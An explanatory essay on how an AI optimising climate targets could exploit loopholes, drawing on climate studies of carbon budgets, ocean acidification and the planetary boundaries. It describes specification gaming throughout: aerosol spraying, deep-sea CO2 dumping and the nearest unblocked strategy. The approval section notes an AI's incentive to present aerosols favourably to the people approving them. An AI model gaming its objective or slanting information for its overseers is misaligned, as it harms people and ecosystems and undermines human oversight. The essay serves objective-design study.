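If an AI's goal covered only carbon dioxide, its cheapest plan would cut carbon dioxide and ignore everything else that warms the planet, such as leaking methane. In simulations for *Allowable carbon emissions lowered by multiple climate targets*, Steinacher, Joos and Stocker (2013) found that the highest carbon dioxide concentration at which warming would likely stay below 3 °C until 2100 ranged from 550 to 870 parts per million, depending on the other gases and on aerosols.

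A designer could instead limit the carbon dioxide equivalent, which combines all the greenhouse gases in one number. But some versions, including one in the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation, also subtract the cooling from aerosols, so an AI could meet the limit by spraying aerosols.

### Adding five limits to the temperature target

Steinacher and his co-authors wanted to know how much carbon dioxide the world could emit if it had to respect several limits at once. They chose six quantities:

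- global mean temperature
- the rise in sea level from the expansion of warming seawater
- the share of the Southern Ocean's surface where aragonite, the mineral in coral skeletons, tends to dissolve
- the loss of surface water with an aragonite saturation state (Ω) above 3, where most coral reefs grow
- the share of cropland where plant growth falls by more than 10%
- the loss of carbon from cropland soils

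For each quantity they set four limits, from strict to lenient, and grouped them into four sets. They then worked out the allowable emissions in four steps:

1. They made 5,000 versions of a fairly simple model of the Earth by varying 19 uncertain settings.
2. They scored each version against 26 sets of observations and kept 1,069.
3. They ran these versions through 55 scenarios for greenhouse gases, up to the year 2300.
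4. They calculated how much fossil carbon the world could emit between 2000 and 2100 and still have a 66% chance of respecting the limits.

The table gives the results for three of the sets, converted to billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Temperature limit | Allowed loss of water with Ω above 3 | Emissions, temperature limit only | Emissions, all six limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 60% | about 1,320 | 660–990 |
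| 2 °C | 75% | about 2,090 | 1,060–1,280 |
| 3 °C | 90% | about 3,360 | about 2,020 |

The extra limits reduced allowable emissions by 40% in the 3 °C set and by a similar proportion in the others. The world has emitted roughly 870 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels since 2000. At today's rate, the remaining allowance for the 2 °C set would run out in about five to ten years.

Meeting all six limits required lower emissions than meeting even the strictest one alone, because different versions of the model broke different limits. For example, in a version where the ocean absorbs little carbon and the planet warms little, the temperature limit holds, but the extra carbon dioxide in the air acidifies the surface water. If two limits each have a 70% chance of holding and their failures are unrelated, both hold only 49% of the time.

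In one group of scenarios, which lacked data on future aerosol emissions, Steinacher and colleagues kept the cooling from air pollution at its 2005 strength, −1.17 watts per square metre. The 3 °C limit alone then allowed up to 5,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 2,750 to 4,400 billion in most other scenarios. These scenarios also omitted some minor greenhouse gases, which accounts for part of the difference. The limit on the loss of reef water still allowed about 2,300 billion tonnes, because that loss depends almost entirely on carbon dioxide.

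These figures come from one model, and the limits are only illustrative. Some are very lenient, and an AI using the 3 °C set would treat an 89% loss of the water suited to reefs as a success. Adding the weakest limits to a target of 1.5 or 2 °C hardly changed allowable emissions. In the commentary *A holistic approach to climate targets* (2013), Joeri Rogelj notes that the list covers only what the model can simulate, so it has no limit for regional sea level or the health effects of air pollution.

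### A worked example with two limits

Suppose an AI has to keep warming at or below 1.5 °C and the average saturation state of the ocean surface at or above 2.5:

minimise cost, with T ≤ 1.5 and Ω ≥ 2.5

The average is now 2.84, according to the science communication group Globaia. Two rough equations are enough to find the cheapest plan:

T = W − S

Ω = 2.84 × (426 / CO₂)^0.74

W is the warming that greenhouse gases alone would cause, and S is the cooling from aerosols. The exponent of 0.74 matches the 40% loss of carbonate given earlier for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The table assumes that the planet starts at exactly 1.5 °C, that emissions continue at today's rate and that aerosols cancel all further warming.

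| Years from now | CO₂ (parts per million) | Aerosol cooling | Temperature | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 426 | 0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.84 |
| 10 | 452 | 0.18 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.72 |
| 20 | 478 | 0.36 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.61 |
| 31 | 506 | 0.56 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.50 |
| 50 | 556 | 0.90 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.33 |

After 31 years, the plan breaks the second limit. More spraying cannot fix this, because S does not appear in the equation for Ω. The result might be slightly worse in a fuller model, because cooling can lower Ω a little, as described earlier.

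The limit on Ω is equivalent to a carbon dioxide limit of 506 parts per million. In *Assessing the remaining carbon budget through the lens of policy-driven acidification*, Avrutin, Goodwin and Ezard (2023) similarly convert a limit on ocean acidification into a limit on carbon. They pair the 1.5 °C limit with a maximum fall in ocean pH of 0.17, based on the area of tropical water suitable for coral growth. If emissions stay at their 2021 rate, even the highest estimate of the carbon budget that meets both limits runs out in 2026.

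The AI in the example still uses aerosols. Without them it would have to stop warming the planet at once, but with them it can let carbon dioxide rise for three more decades. Because the goal does not reward it for staying away from a limit, it lets the ocean reach its limit of 2.5. Afterwards, the world depends on aerosols for 0.56 °C of cooling.

The AI also has to obey its temperature and ocean limits separately. Every ten years, the algorithm that Avrutin and colleagues used sets a new path for emissions. It can follow the limit that requires deeper cuts, follow the easier one, or average the two. Their algorithm did not include aerosols. If it did, the temperature limit would require no emissions cuts, so following the easier limit would mean no cuts at all, and averaging would give only half the cuts the ocean limit requires.

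### Meeting both limits and still doing damage

The picture changes if the AI can also capture carbon dioxide from chimneys and pump it into the deep sea:

1. Carbon dioxide reaches 506 parts per million in year 31 and must stop rising.
2. At today's rate, the air gains about 20 billion tonnes a year. Power stations and factories emit more than that, so the AI captures 20 billion tonnes a year and pumps it several kilometres down, where most of it would stay for centuries.
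3. Aerosols hold the temperature at 1.5 °C.
4. Both readings stay within their limits, and most of the world's fossil fuel use continues.

Over 50 years, this would put 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into the deep ocean. If spread evenly, it would use up roughly a fifth of the carbonate there, but the loss near the pipes would be far greater. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Ocean acidification* explains that the usual indicator measures the saturation state of surface seawater, so it would barely change.

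The AI would choose this plan only if capturing and pumping the gas cost less than the emissions cuts it replaced. The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, is also an obstacle because it lets its members store carbon dioxide under the seabed but not in the water. But an AI with this objective would have no reason to obey the treaty unless its designers added that condition.

Alternatively, the AI could move the damage to land by planting fast-growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. If each hectare removed 10 tonnes a year, removing 20 billion tonnes a year would take 2 billion hectares, more than all the world's cropland. Even a quarter of that would be half the size of Canada. Forests would shrink and food would become more expensive, but neither effect would count against the plan.

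### The planetary boundaries

A designer might respond by adding limits on forests, fresh water and other natural systems. The planetary boundaries framework already sets limits for nine processes: climate change, damage to the living world, nutrient pollution, synthetic substances, land use, fresh water, ocean acidification, aerosols and the ozone layer. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026), an article on the Potsdam Institute's latest annual assessment, reports that the world has crossed the first seven.

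The boundary for ocean acidification is an average surface Ω of 2.86, which is 80% of the pre-industrial value of 3.57. The average is now 2.84, just past the boundary and in the zone of "increasing risk". High risk begins at 2.5. Globaia reports that more than 40% of the surface and up to 60% of the water below it have crossed the boundary.

Until 2025, scientists thought this boundary had not been crossed. Findlay et al. (2025) then reanalysed it with revised estimates of the pre-industrial ocean and found that it had. That finding depends on very small differences. If the pre-industrial value had been 3.54 instead of 3.57, the boundary would be 2.83 and today's average would still be inside it. The chemical trend is much more certain than the date of the crossing.

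It's also unclear whether 80% is the right level. *Revisiting the ocean acidification planetary boundary* (Findlay and Feely, 2026) reports that it fails both criteria scientists originally used to justify it. Parts of the Arctic Ocean are already corrosive to aragonite, and keeping all warm-water reefs in good conditions for growth would require 85%. An AI that held the ocean at exactly 80% would meet its goal even though some reefs lacked those conditions.

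As an objective for an AI, the boundaries would be:

minimise cost, with all nine processes inside their boundaries

No plan could meet this goal immediately, so the designers would have to add deadlines for returning to each boundary. Aerosols alone could never meet it, because the climate boundary includes a carbon dioxide limit of 350 parts per million. By the rough formula above, that concentration would also bring Ω back to about 3.3, well inside the acidification boundary. The carbon dioxide limit would therefore provide most of the protection for the ocean surface.

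The aerosol boundary would do little to restrain spraying. It sets a limit of 0.1 on the difference between the hemispheres in how much sunlight aerosols block. The difference is currently 0.063, with more haze in the north. An AI could spray both hemispheres equally without changing the difference, or reduce it by spraying more in the south. In the original version of the ARISE simulations described earlier, about 80% of the sulfur went into the Southern Hemisphere.

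The nine processes also don't measure human welfare. A plan that made food scarce could restore forests and reduce fertiliser use, and it would be penalised only if the cost term covered the people who went hungry. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) addresses this by adding social and economic minimums to the environmental limits. Its agent learned previously unknown policies that kept two very simple model worlds within these bounds. This shows that an agent can learn from such a goal, but the models are too simple to show what the agent would do to a real economy.

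### Longer lists and uncertain limits

Findlay and Feely say that protecting marine ecosystems may require more boundaries. *Pathways for avoiding ocean biogeochemical damage* (Bourgeois, Torres and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2013 approach to 14 measures, including marine heat waves, oxygen, plankton and Arctic sea ice, with four limits for each. But the strictest limits on plankton, sea ice and corrosive Arctic water would be hard to stay within even with low emissions. An AI told to stay within every limit might find no acceptable plan, and its designers would have to decide which limits to relax.

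Many of the limits rest on little evidence. Some marine animals die when oxygen falls to 8.6 milligrams per litre, while others survive until almost none is left, so no single oxygen limit suits them all. For heat waves, Bourgeois and colleagues spaced the limits evenly at 90, 180, 270 and 360 days a year. An optimiser would treat the difference between 89 and 91 days as decisive, although nothing special happens to the ocean at 90 days.

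Harm to ecosystems is hard to use directly as a target. Warming, acidification and loss of oxygen happen together, and Findlay and Feely point out that scientists often can't tell which of them caused a change in a species. They suggest monitoring a small group of species known to be sensitive to acidification. That would help people notice damage, but an AI scored on those species might protect them and neglect the rest.

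### Damage priced in money

A designer who does not want to set limits could give every kind of damage a price:

minimise cost of emissions cuts + cost of aerosols + total priced damage

The AI then has to choose between preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide and emitting it while cancelling its warming. Suppose 1 °C of aerosol cooling costs $20 billion a year. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause 0.45 °C of warming, so cancelling it costs $9 billion a year, or about 90 cents per tonne over a century. If p is the price of the damage that the aerosols cause or leave behind for each tonne, the AI will prevent the emission only when:

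cost of preventing it < $0.90 + p

With p at zero, it makes almost no emissions cuts. With p at $10, it makes the cuts that cost less than about $11 a tonne, and at $60, those that cost less than about $61. As in DICE, the plan depends heavily on the assumed damage. Most of p is the value of things nobody buys or sells, such as a healthy reef.

The value of p also depends on how much the AI discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $60 of damage a century from now counts as $22 today. At 3%, it counts as $3. Acidification builds up slowly, so a high discount rate gives it almost no weight in the plan. Similarly, if prices are based on people's income, the same drought counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one.

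The cheapest plan sacrifices anything worth less than it costs to protect, including anything that has not been given a price. Unlike fixed limits, prices can also account for the benefits of aerosols. If cooling prevents deaths from heat, as Harding and colleagues tentatively found, the AI can weigh those lives against the side effects. But the choice of prices is not purely scientific. Where damage increases gradually, Bourgeois and colleagues call the acceptable amount an ethical or economic question.

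### Forbidding aerosols or requiring approval

The most direct way to prevent the aerosol plan is to remove it from the action set:

minimise cost, with T ≤ 1.5 and no aerosol injection

If the ban works, the emissions cuts that limit warming also protect the ocean. Avrutin and colleagues ran their model with emissions as the only control and warming targets between 1.5 and 2.1 °C. Ocean pH fell by 0.135 to 0.20, which kept it near or within their limits even though the goal did not include pH. An AI could still cause some damage, for example by relying heavily on methane cuts and leaving more carbon dioxide in the sea.

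If the ban covers only the stratosphere, the AI could still spray sea salt to brighten low clouds, or leave the sulfur filters off power stations. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. When the rules forbid an optimiser's best plan, it picks the most similar one they allow. A ban on every deliberate way of reflecting sunlight would rule out more of these alternatives, but it might also forbid painting roofs white.

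A ban on considering aerosols could also exclude a plan that people would choose after careful thought. Emissions cuts alone may not be enough to meet the limit, as in MIND's runs with high climate sensitivity, and some reefs might survive only with temporary cooling. An AI under such a ban can't tell a government what aerosols would add.

If aerosols required human approval, the AI could propose them but would have to plan without them until people agreed. But it could still postpone emissions cuts without approval, as in the early decades of a plan like MIND's, and ask to spray only once nothing else could meet the limit. One safeguard is to require that, in every year before approval, the plan could still meet its limit without aerosols. Any delay that relied on later spraying would then need approval before it began.

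This safeguard fails if the limit is already out of reach, and the AI should then report that. Approval also depends on who gives it and what information they have. If the AI's score improves when people approve, it has an incentive to present aerosols favourably. A vote taken in 2030 could also commit people to a programme lasting until 2130.

### The case for a single simple target

Defenders of a temperature target can point out that every alternative has its own loopholes and adds decisions for people to argue about. Even Steinacher and colleagues accept that temperature is a convenient measure. It comes early in the chain from emissions to damage, and it can stand in for effects that are hard to assess directly. Avrutin and colleagues say a single carbon budget makes it easier for scientists and policymakers to communicate.

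More measures also mean more chances of a faulty reading. If each of 14 measures had an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, there would be a 51% chance that at least one was. An optimiser could exploit that error, or abandon a good plan because of it.

There is also a democratic argument for a single number, which voters can understand and debate more easily than 14. A long list can make political choices look like scientific ones. Rogelj says no model can objectively rank the objectives, because the ranking depends on judgements about values and risk.

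These are good arguments for a short list, but they are not reasons to choose temperature over carbon dioxide, which is as simple a target and is easier to measure. Steinacher and colleagues recommend a separate target for carbon dioxide because the gas directly controls acidification. Pairing that target with a temperature limit would also cover methane and other warming gases. An AI with both limits could not rely on aerosols alone, though the plan to pump carbon dioxide into the deep sea would still satisfy both.
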